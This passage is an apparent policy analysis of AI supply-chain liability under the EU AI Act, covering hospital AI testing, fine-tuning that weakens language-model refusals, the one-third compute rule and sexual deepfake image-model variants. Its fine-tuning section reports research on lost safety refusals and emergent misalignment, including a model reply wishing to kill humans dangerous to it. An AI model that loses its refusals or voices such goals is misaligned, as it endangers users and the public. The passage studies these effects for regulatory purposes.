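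Cooperation is also weak after an accident. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, investigate it and work with the authorities. Schnurr points out that the article places no matching duty on the provider's suppliers, who have to help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. A provider must also keep the logs that are under its control, but if its system relies on another company's model over the internet, it typically has no access to that company's logs.

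### The cooperation duties after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the two paragraphs of Article 25 that require companies in a supply chain to help one another.

Under Article 25(2), a system's first provider has to help whoever becomes its new provider, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The amended text specifies three things that this help includes, where they are relevant:

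- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the provider's obligations;
- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The hospital lacks much the same things, but it can't demand them because the duty is owed to a new provider, and in this case there isn't one.

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. Each agreement must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's AI Office may also publish free, voluntary model terms for these contracts.

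An exemption covers tools, services, processes and components, other than general-purpose models, that a third party makes publicly available under a free and open-source licence. If vendor C draws its charts with a free software library, it needs no agreement with the volunteers who maintain the library. If it uses an open-weight language model to summarise nurses' notes, it does need an agreement with the model's developer, which may not know that vendor C exists. Free online services aren't automatically exempt, since they seldom come with an open-source licence.

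It is doubtful that Article 25(4) covers the link between Systems A and C. System C uses System A's output, which might make vendor A a supplier to vendor C, but the two companies have no contract. Schnurr argues that the duty should arise only between parties with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, he warns, rules for high-risk AI would spread to large parts of the digital economy, including companies that cannot know where their products end up. His worry is reasonable for a search engine that an agent happens to consult, but in the hospital his reading would leave vendors A and C with no duty to each other under Article 25(4). The hospital couldn't invoke the article either, since it is not a provider, and would have to negotiate for advance notice of updates when it buys the systems.

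### Whether authorities can fine a company that doesn't cooperate

In March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. Both changes survived negotiations with the member states. The final text of Article 25(4) expressly names AI models, and the European Parliament and Council added the obligations under Article 25(2) and (4) to the infringements listed in Article 99(4). Once the duties apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower.

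The new entry refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. The developer of a general-purpose model is a provider, so the entry covers it. A firm that supplies only a dataset or a software tool is arguably neither a provider nor an operator. If such a firm refused an agreement, an authority might be able to fine only the firm's customer.

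The hospital will have to wait until August 2028 for even this much, because medical devices fall under the later of the two start dates for the high-risk rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited. Medical device law could justify limiting Article 25 in this way, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Device makers already have extensive safety duties, but a rule written for one device at a time might not cover a score that passes between vendors.

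### What suppliers object to

Suppliers' first worry is that an honest answer to vendor C's questions could reveal source code, internal documentation or how well a model performs, which competitors would like to know. Details of security weaknesses could also help an attacker. Under Article 25(5), the duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 leave trade secrets and intellectual property protected. Article 25(5) doesn't mention paragraph 4, although recital 88 of the Act makes the same point about suppliers generally.

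Schnurr suggests choosing the disclosure channel by how sensitive the information is. A supplier could publish general facts, such as an input's purpose and main functions, and share test results with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material could go to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it without passing it on. This answers most of the objection in the hospital's case, because vendor C needs to know that the share of elderly patients in the low-risk class has risen fivefold, not to see vendor A's source code. Schnurr acknowledges that the regulator route has a legal weakness, because the supplier owes the information to the provider and Article 25(4) does not say that telling an authority would be enough.

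A second objection is the burden on suppliers. A supplier with thousands of customers could receive thousands of broad or speculative questionnaires, and urgent requests might get lost among them. Schnurr replies that a supplier need only answer requests necessary for a specific obligation under the Act. The more an input affects the risks of the final system, the more a provider should be able to ask about it. Standard templates would also help, and he suggests starting from the model documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These limits are sensible, but a provider often can't tell how much an input affects the risk until it has some of the information it is asking for.

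Suppliers might also stop selling to high-risk users. This concerns Schnurr because AI could do a great deal of good in medicine and other high-risk fields. He proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk uses by saying so clearly, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it. He also expects providers to favour suppliers that help them comply.

Some suppliers can threaten to withdraw more credibly than others. A developer of a general language model may earn little from hospitals and could leave without much loss. Vendor A, which sells a surgical risk score, has no lower-risk market to move to, and telling the makers of connected products about an update would cost it far less than the assessment it has already paid for.

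### How many hospitals test what they buy

If vendors don't share what they know, hospitals have to rely on their own tests. The best figures come from the United States, where no equivalent of Article 25 applies.

A study by Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital technology, according to the trade site MedTech Dive. EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren't testing their predictive AI models for bias* gives the sample as 2,425 acute care hospitals. Predictive models were in use at 65% of hospitals, and 79% of those hospitals had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. So fewer than three in ten of all US hospitals used predictive models and had checked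 them locally for bias.

Hospitals were more likely to test their AI if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger group. Those that bought a finished product, and so knew least about the model, were less likely to test it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports the researchers' possible explanations, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that testing isn't required.

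More recent figures look somewhat better. The US health department's technology policy office found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier (ASTP, 2025). Most of these hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters said that several bodies were accountable for the evaluation, which may mean that scrutiny is thorough or that each body relies on the others.

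The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a year-long study to an afternoon's work in a spreadsheet. Partial testing is especially a problem when systems are linked. If the hospital in Schnurr's case had tested only System A after the update, it would have found a more accurate score and concluded that nothing was wrong.

What hospitals have to test is also changing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* bases the finding in its title on survey answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. A hospital can test a predictive model by comparing its risk scores with recorded deaths. Testing a generative model that drafts discharge letters is harder, because it is less clear what to compare the letters with and someone has to read them.

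An older case shows what a capable hospital can find out. Epic, a large US supplier of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021. That year, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, by Wong and colleagues, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

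The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic's documentation reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. The team needed only the model's scores and the hospital's records, not access to the model's inner workings. But this was a university hospital with its own data scientists, and the patients studied were treated in 2018 and 2019.

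### What a hospital can assess by itself

The Michigan study measured how well a system had worked on the deployer's own patients, which is one part of a risk assessment that a deployer can do without help. The hospital in Schnurr's case could do the same for each of its four systems and for the whole chain. It could count the patients who deteriorated without an alarm, split the result by age, and compare the months before and after each update. It could also map which systems feed which others, check whether nurses have time to answer the alarms, and disconnect System C from the score if something looked wrong.

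The amended Act makes bias tests easier. Under the new Article 4a, deployers may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so a hospital that relies on this permission has to run the analysis itself and can send the vendor only the findings. The article does not require these tests, so a hospital short of money or statisticians can skip them.

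Other parts of the assessment need a little cooperation from the vendors. Before switching to the new version of System A, the hospital could score last year's patients with both versions and count how many changed risk group. In the invented example, it would have seen many patients over 80 move into the low-risk group before any of them was on a ward with a loose alarm threshold. Vendor A would only have to supply the update early and keep the old version running for a while. The hospital would also need test access to System C to learn what the alarm would do with the new scores.

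A hospital can't tell from its own records why a model fails, whether an attacker could manipulate it, or whether a rare fault that has already hurt someone elsewhere will occur on its own wards. It depends on the vendors for those parts of the assessment. Only Vendor A can correct the score for every customer at once. If it hosts the system, it can see each score it sends out and restore the old version within hours, but it can't see the alarm threshold that another company's product sets based on that score.

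## Fine-tuned language models: what changes in the model and when the law notices

The hospital could see from its patients' outcomes that an update had done harm. A company that fine-tunes a language model may have no such signal, because fine-tuning can change behaviour the company never meant to change and has no reason to measure.

Suppose the software firm behind the home insurer's claims program downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and trains it further on old claims letters, which contain nothing about weapons or self-harm. The firm confirms that the model now reads policies more accurately, then ships the new version without checking whether it still refuses to help somebody forge a repair invoice.

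### What harmless training data do to refusals

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, including a request for dangerous instructions. Further training, called alignment, teaches it to answer helpfully and to refuse some requests. A customer's fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that alignment did, so it can weaken the refusals even if no example in the fine-tuning data mentions them.

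Qi and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023, in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to Williams and colleagues, that study found that ordinary, widely used datasets could degrade safety in both open models and models that customers access over the internet. Narrower material can have the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model became less safe after training on school maths problems. Other researchers searched for the harmless examples that degraded safety most, and found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats stood out.

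Llama 2 is an old model, but researchers were still finding the effect in 2026. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four earlier studies for the finding that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. Some of this research deliberately looked for damaging examples, so 100 is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary firm should expect. The largest figure is also closer to a worst case, and it comes from models that take sound as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three of them with four harmless datasets and two safety benchmarks. Attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded less than 10% of the time before training, and up to 87% of the time after training on a selected subset of the harmless recordings.

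People can also remove safeguards on purpose, at relatively low cost and with little loss of capability.

### Models adapted for medicine

Medical models are a useful test because their developers care about safety and their buyers are cautious. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested whether medical fine-tuning made models safer when they might direct a robot caring for patients. It found no significant benefit overall. UltraMedical became consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The effect on MedGemma depended on the model's size. Because the results vary so much, the claims firm would have to test its own model rather than rely on a standard figure.

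According to the paper, training on clinical questions and answers rewards a model for doing what it is asked, which may weaken its refusals. UltraMedical's improvement suggests this is avoidable, but only if someone designs the training with safety in mind.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Weakened refusals do harm only when somebody asks for something harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow task badly leads it to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

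The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, answered with code that contained security flaws. Models trained on these examples wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. It did not appear after training on secure code. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect, since it did not appear when the users in the training data had said that they wanted the same code for educational purposes.

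The effect also appears outside programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. Each question received a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers from any of the fields caused significant misalignment, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for a law firm that wants to train a model on its old letters of advice, because a reviewer is likely to miss subtle errors.

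But a real archive contains mostly sound advice, while every answer in those datasets was wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025), a paper about explaining models' internal states, indicates how much this matters. The researchers trained two open-weight models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, separately on risky financial advice, encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, and bad medical advice, producing six models. Half of each model's training data was ordinary chat. Only one of the six, trained on the financial advice, showed significant emergent misalignment, at a rate of 18%, plus or minus 8 points. On this evidence, a firm with reasonably good data has more reason to worry about weaker refusals than about a model that turns hostile.

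Giordani questions whether the misbehaviour is new. The study compares three versions of the Qwen programming model: the base model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after training on insecure code. One test used a reply in which an assistant, asked to make a wish, says it would like to kill humans who are dangerous to it. The aligned model gave this reply a very low probability, while the base model and the model trained on insecure code gave it much higher, similar probabilities. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code probably eroded the earlier alignment, so behaviour already present in the base model returned.

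In a second test, Giordani examined gradients, which show the direction in which a training example would push the parameters. The test compared insecure code given to an ordinary user with identical code given to a user who wanted it for education. The two often pushed the parameters in unrelated or even opposite directions, which suggests that the apparent intention behind an answer affects what a model learns from it. The experiments cover only one family of models, and Giordani doesn't claim that the gradients prove the cause.

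Blame depends partly on which explanation is right. If narrow training creates the misbehaviour, the downstream developer's data caused it. If the training uncovers misbehaviour already latent in the model, the original developer sold a model whose good behaviour a few thousand examples could undo, and was better placed than its customers to know this.

### Who can test a fine-tuned model

*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, describes the downstream developer as "the party best positioned to measure and repair the resulting drift". Lexsi Labs, which licenses the library, has a commercial interest in that view, but the view is plausible. The claims firm has both versions of its model, so it can send the same few hundred harmful requests to each and count the refusals without knowing anything about the original training data. This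 is much easier than the hospital's task of tracing an error through products from several vendors.

One good score may still be misleading, because the study for the Canadian institute found that fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent. The firm should therefore repeat its tests. If it finds and repairs damage, it also needs to test again after the next round of training, because *SafeTune* does not show whether repairs last.

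An original developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can run the same comparison before releasing the new version to the customer. Inspecting the training data is a poor substitute, because a filter will find nothing to flag in harmless examples. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once others have downloaded it. The number of derivatives also makes it harder to examine each one. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small models.

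### The one-third rule

The AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties separate from those for high-risk systems. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), a downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models.

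Under the guidelines, a modification indicates such a change if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP.

A downstream developer may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. In that case a fixed threshold applies:

- For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
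- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These fixed thresholds are usually stricter than the real ones because they are based on an original model that only just reached the level at which the Commission classifies it as general-purpose or presumes systemic risk, so a downstream developer gains nothing by not knowing the original figure.

A company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning a model has to document only its own modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of those data. The original developer remains responsible for documenting the rest. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too. The new provider must then also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against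 cyberattack.

If a customer supplies the data but the fine-tuning runs on the original developer's servers, it can be unclear who modified the model. The European Commission wants to decide this case by case and suggests that control of the model's parameters may be an important factor. Under that approach, the original developer could remain the provider even after a very large modification.

The legislative changes of 2026 seem to have left the one-third criterion unchanged. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown from the end of July, covers the Digital Omnibus and the guidance on general-purpose models, and reports no change to the criterion. Enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August, and its AI Office sent them the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler,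 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### A worked example

For many large language models, the guidelines allow an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the original developer trained the claims firm's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. This is above 10^23, the Commission's indicative level for a general-purpose model, and well below 10^25, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A third of the training compute is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

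The firm trains once on its letters, which total 10 million tokens. The table compares this training run with the thresholds and with a run on 100 short examples, assuming 500 tokens per example.

| | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 times |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Fixed threshold if the original figure is unknown | about 690 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 1/7 |
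| The firm's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 | 1/500,000 |
| 100 short examples | 50,000 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 1/100 million |

If fine-tuning updates the same model, one third of the original compute means one third of the original number of training tokens, because the model's size cancels out of the comparison. The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would apply equally to small and large models.

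The Commission's calculations assume that a modern Nvidia chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, one chip would complete the claims firm's training in about 16 minutes but would need about 15 years to reach the threshold.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications by the same company count together. The answer could matter to a company that repeatedly trains a model on trillions of tokens, but the claims firm could retrain every month for 40,000 years before its combined modifications reached the threshold.

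### Whether compute tracks risk

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. For models with systemic risk, the AI Office assumed in 2025, when the rule was still a draft, that no existing modification would qualify, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The case for the threshold is mostly practical. A company can calculate its compute before it starts training, without hiring a safety expert or waiting for an authority's opinion. In its FAQ, the European Commission argues that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. Thousands of small firms make modifications that present little danger, and many could not afford legal advice to confirm this. These firms also remain subject to other rules, including the separate rule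 on changes of purpose that applied to the hiring tool.

Compute is a poor measure of safety, though. In the experiments, models lost their refusals after training runs hundreds of thousands or even millions of times too small to reach the threshold. Conversely, somebody could exceed the threshold by training a model on 5 trillion tokens of Portuguese and leave it no more dangerous than before.

Compute does not track capability especially well either. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it to use tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in the original training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A downstream developer could therefore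 change a model's capabilities substantially and remain far below the threshold.

The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act in such cases, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model. Orrick reads them this way. If somebody stripped the safeguards from an advanced open-weight model with little compute, the Commission could argue that the systemic risk had changed and that the modifier was now the provider. But the Commission states in its published answers that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A company that relied on those answers would have a reasonable complaint, even though neither the answers nor the guidelines are legally binding.

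Lowering the threshold would not by itself protect anyone from a claims program with weakened refusals. If the rule covered the firm's 16 minutes of training, the firm would have to describe its data and adopt a copyright policy. It would not have to test the model's safety, because the model has no systemic risk. It could also avoid the documentation duty by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence. To deal with ordinary fine-tuning, the EU would have to change both who has duties and what those duties are.

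### California's vetoed alternative

California's legislature passed a similar threshold in 2024 but placed more duties on the original developer. Senate Bill 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model became responsible for a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. This compute threshold is 30% of the minimum for an original model, which is close to the EU's fraction, but the bill set it as a fixed number.

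Under the bill, a model with smaller modifications counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both its own model and the derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties. This made the original developer responsible for the effects of cheap fine-tuning, but it also gave developers of open-weight models a duty of care over copies they could neither see nor recall.

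Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to regulating models based on their cost and size, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. The same objection applies to the EU's rule.

The Commission's reasoning includes a weaker version of the Californian approach. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications. But the duty to assess systemic risk applies only to the most advanced models, so it doesn't cover an 8-billion-parameter model in an insurance office.

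### Regulating the firms that modify models

Lawmakers could combine the three responses that Williams and colleagues weigh. If they regulated downstream developers directly, an authority could act against a company that had made a model dangerous without going through the original developer. Well-meaning firms would know what was expected of them, and even light duties, such as registering a modification, would show the authorities who was changing which models.

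Aviation already works this way. A company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the modification's effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. Minor changes get lighter treatment. A comparable rule for AI might require the claims firm to show that its model still passes the original model's safety tests.

The main difficulty in regulating firms that modify models is the number of firms. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. If every firm had to produce a full safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its setting, some small companies would leave the market and others would ignore the rules in the hope that nobody checked. There might also be too few competent people to write or review the safety cases.

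A firm can detect a loss of refusals by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, so limited access to the underlying model is less of an obstacle here than with other risks. Requiring firms only to run and record this test would cost them far less than requiring a safety case. The test would not reveal every dangerous new capability, but it would catch the loss of refusals that fine-tuning often causes by accident.

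### Making original developers guard against modification

Lawmakers could instead require the original developer to prepare for what its customers will do. The developer could experimentally fine-tune its model before release, leave a safety margin for the expected damage, vet customers and tell them which changes are safe. In the EU, sellers of chemicals that can be turned into explosives have comparable duties. They must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions.

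This approach involves fewer companies, and many of them already do some of these things. It also works well for accidental damage. If harmless fine-tuning usually weakens a model's refusals, the original developer can discover this once and warn everyone, so thousands of customers don't each have to discover it themselves.

It is weakest for open-weight models, for which monitoring and vetting are largely impractical. An authority might also have no power over a downstream developer that ignored the warnings. A company could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent from doing. Williams and colleagues also worry that original developers might store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they are monitoring use.

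If the developer of a hosted model had to test it after fine-tuning, the developer could catch the damage done by the maths problems and the claims letters without anyone reading the customer's files. A required search of the training data for dangerous content would miss these examples.

### Relying on liability and guidance

The third approach adds no binding rules about modification. Courts would apply tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), and governments would publish advice on good practice.

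Liability does not require anyone to list the risks beforehand, and companies whose modifications never hurt anyone do not have to pay. A downstream developer that adapts a model for one field may also foresee the dangers there better than the original developer can. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to revise. It can influence what a court regards as reasonable care, and a small firm can cite it when asking its supplier for information.

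An injured person would have to show that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm. If the claims program helped a fraudster, the victim would need to know whether the original model would have refused. Tests run before and after fine-tuning would be strong evidence, but a firm worried about being sued may prefer not to run them. Courts also develop the law slowly, and the firms with the least money are the least likely to follow voluntary advice.

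Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. They consider it plausible, though, that adapted image models have produced some of the deepfakes in the news. With so few verified cases, it is hard to justify heavy duties for everyone who fine-tunes a text model. The lack of cases is weaker evidence that fine-tuning is safe, because few of the people affected could tell that a modified model was involved.

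### A test based on what the modifier knows

Williams and colleagues would regulate downstream developers only if enough harm occurred despite guidance and duties for original developers. Under the rules they sketch, a downstream developer would have duties only if it had modified a model that was already regulated. It must also have intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its modification might create an unacceptable risk. It would have to register, and then show that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective countermeasures.

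Compute would be only one of several warning signs under the second condition. Others would be a marked rise in ability at tasks used in high-risk fields and an explicit warning from the original developer. This condition comes closer than the one-third rule to what the experiments measured, because it would cover anyone who knowingly removed a regulated model's refusals, however little training that took.

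A rule based on knowledge is harder to apply when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals by accident. A firm that never tests its model doesn't know that the refusals have weakened, so the rule gives it a reason not to test. The original developer could remove some of that advantage by publishing how far refusals fell in its own fine-tuning experiments and warning where the resulting risk would be unacceptable. A customer that had received the warning would have reason to believe that its own training carried that risk, even if it had run no tests.

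## Image models adapted to make sexual deepfakes

Unlike the claims firm, which weakened its model's refusals by accident, people who adapt an image model to depict a particular woman do it deliberately. They need nobody's permission because they have the model on their own computers. Many then share the adapted model, which lets strangers make realistic fake pictures of her, often sexual ones, without her consent.

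### Counting the variants

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted variants of image models on Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where people share AI models. They generated no images, to avoid adding to the harm, and relied on the names, descriptions, labels and download figures on the sites.

Civitai let uploaders label a variant as depicting a celebrity. By the end of 2024, 34,439 variants had this label, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. One person labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The variants came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one variant each. The largest number from a single account was 975.

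The researchers then looked more closely at 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open-weight image models, leaving out variants that few people had downloaded. They judged from names and descriptions that 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants, about 2,080 in all, were meant to depict a real person. Of these, 96% depicted women.

These figures don't measure how many sexual images people made. Uploaders had tagged about 15% of the celebrity variants "sexy" and far fewer with anything more explicit, but the site's rules gave them a reason to avoid such tags. Someone who downloaded a variant might have made no images with it or thousands. Some variants may appear on both sites, which would inflate the closer count, but the study could not include variants that people kept or shared privately.

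### What each party could see and stop

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, the original developers of Stable Diffusion and Flux respectively, decided whether to release the models' parameters. Once people had downloaded them, the developers could neither see what anybody made nor stop it, because each copy runs offline and keeps working even if the developer withdraws the model. A carmaker can recall a faulty car by writing to the registered owners, most of whom will want the repair. The developer of an open-weight model has no list of users, and those making deepfakes would ignore a recall.

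The maker of a variant chooses the person it depicts and knows what it is for. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined. Money doesn't seem to be the main motive, since tips for all the celebrity variants on Civitai came to only about $1,500. Making a variant doesn't bring duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, and the adaptation uses far less.

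A hosting site can't see the pictures that people make at home, but it can see each variant's name, description, sample images and uploader. Civitai's rules forbade sexual pictures of real people on the site but didn't clearly forbid variants that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. Hugging Face's stricter rules prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, but the researchers still found almost 200 variants depicting real people there.

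Enforcement was better for images of children. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no variant designed to depict real-looking minors. Civitai could therefore police uploads when it chose to. But it had helped users obtain models of real adults. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer a reward for a model of a named person. At least one request was for a model of a private individual.

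Hugging Face can see more when a model runs on its own servers, as it does in the small web applications it calls Spaces. Investigators for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) set up their own image tools on the site and recorded what visitors asked for. They found that 73% of requests were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. These figures cover only visitors to a few experimental tools. The investigators also reviewed nearly 500 existing Spaces. According to a letter to Hugging Face from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), they found signs that 3% checked the images they produced, and found none that checked what users typed or uploaded.

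Detecting sexual deepfakes automatically is harder than detecting nudity, because some people make explicit pictures of themselves or of consenting adults. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, a technical note for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Faddoul argue that a detector must also establish whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in the result. A detector that does this still cannot determine whether the person consented.

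Payment firms had no access to the files, but they could cut off a host's income. They had not always done so. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe was processing payments for sites that produced sexual deepfakes. In May 2025, Civitai lost its card processor, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That same month it banned models of real people, 404 Media reported, citing pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Another site, Tensor.Art, also gave way to payment firms, but it restricted pornographic content in general as well as celebrities. Payment firms can force a change quickly, but they have no duty to the people in the pictures and little reason to spare lawful material.

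The variants stayed in circulation after Civitai banned them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about one-seventh of the number the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai. Users may have moved others elsewhere, and people who had already downloaded a variant still had it.

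### Whom the laws target

Britain, the EU and the United States have passed laws on sexual deepfakes since 2025, but the laws apply to different people. The main American law is the federal Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025.

| | UK offences | EU ban | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | No offence unless it made the model for illegal images | Must have adequate safeguards if it markets a system | No duty |
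| Maker of a variant | Offence if the variant is for illegal images | Same duty as the developer, if the maker counts as a provider | No duty |
| Hosting site | Must remove generators of child abuse images once it knows of them | No duty merely for hosting, though other EU law applies | Must remove reported images within 48 hours |
| Person who makes an image | Offence | Ban on use, which may not reach private individuals | No offence |
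| Person who shares it | Offence | Left to national criminal law | Offence |

#### The UK offence

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering anything "made or adapted for use for creating" sexual abuse images of children. The definition includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a file of model parameters. Someone who downloads a model adapted for this purpose can be guilty even if they never generate an image. The maximum sentence is five years, and company directors who consent to the offence are also guilty of it.

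The offence depends on what a tool was made or adapted for. A developer that releases a general image model therefore does not seem to commit it, even if someone else later adapts the model to make abuse images. A host is exempt if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. Other suppliers have to prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they were supplying. The exemption protects hosts from prosecution over files they have never examined, but it also gives them little reason to check what users upload.

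Parliament passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, but in late August the official online text still marked this offence as not in force, with no start date. The Act also creates an offence covering generators of intimate images, which applies to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists provisions on these generators among those in force.

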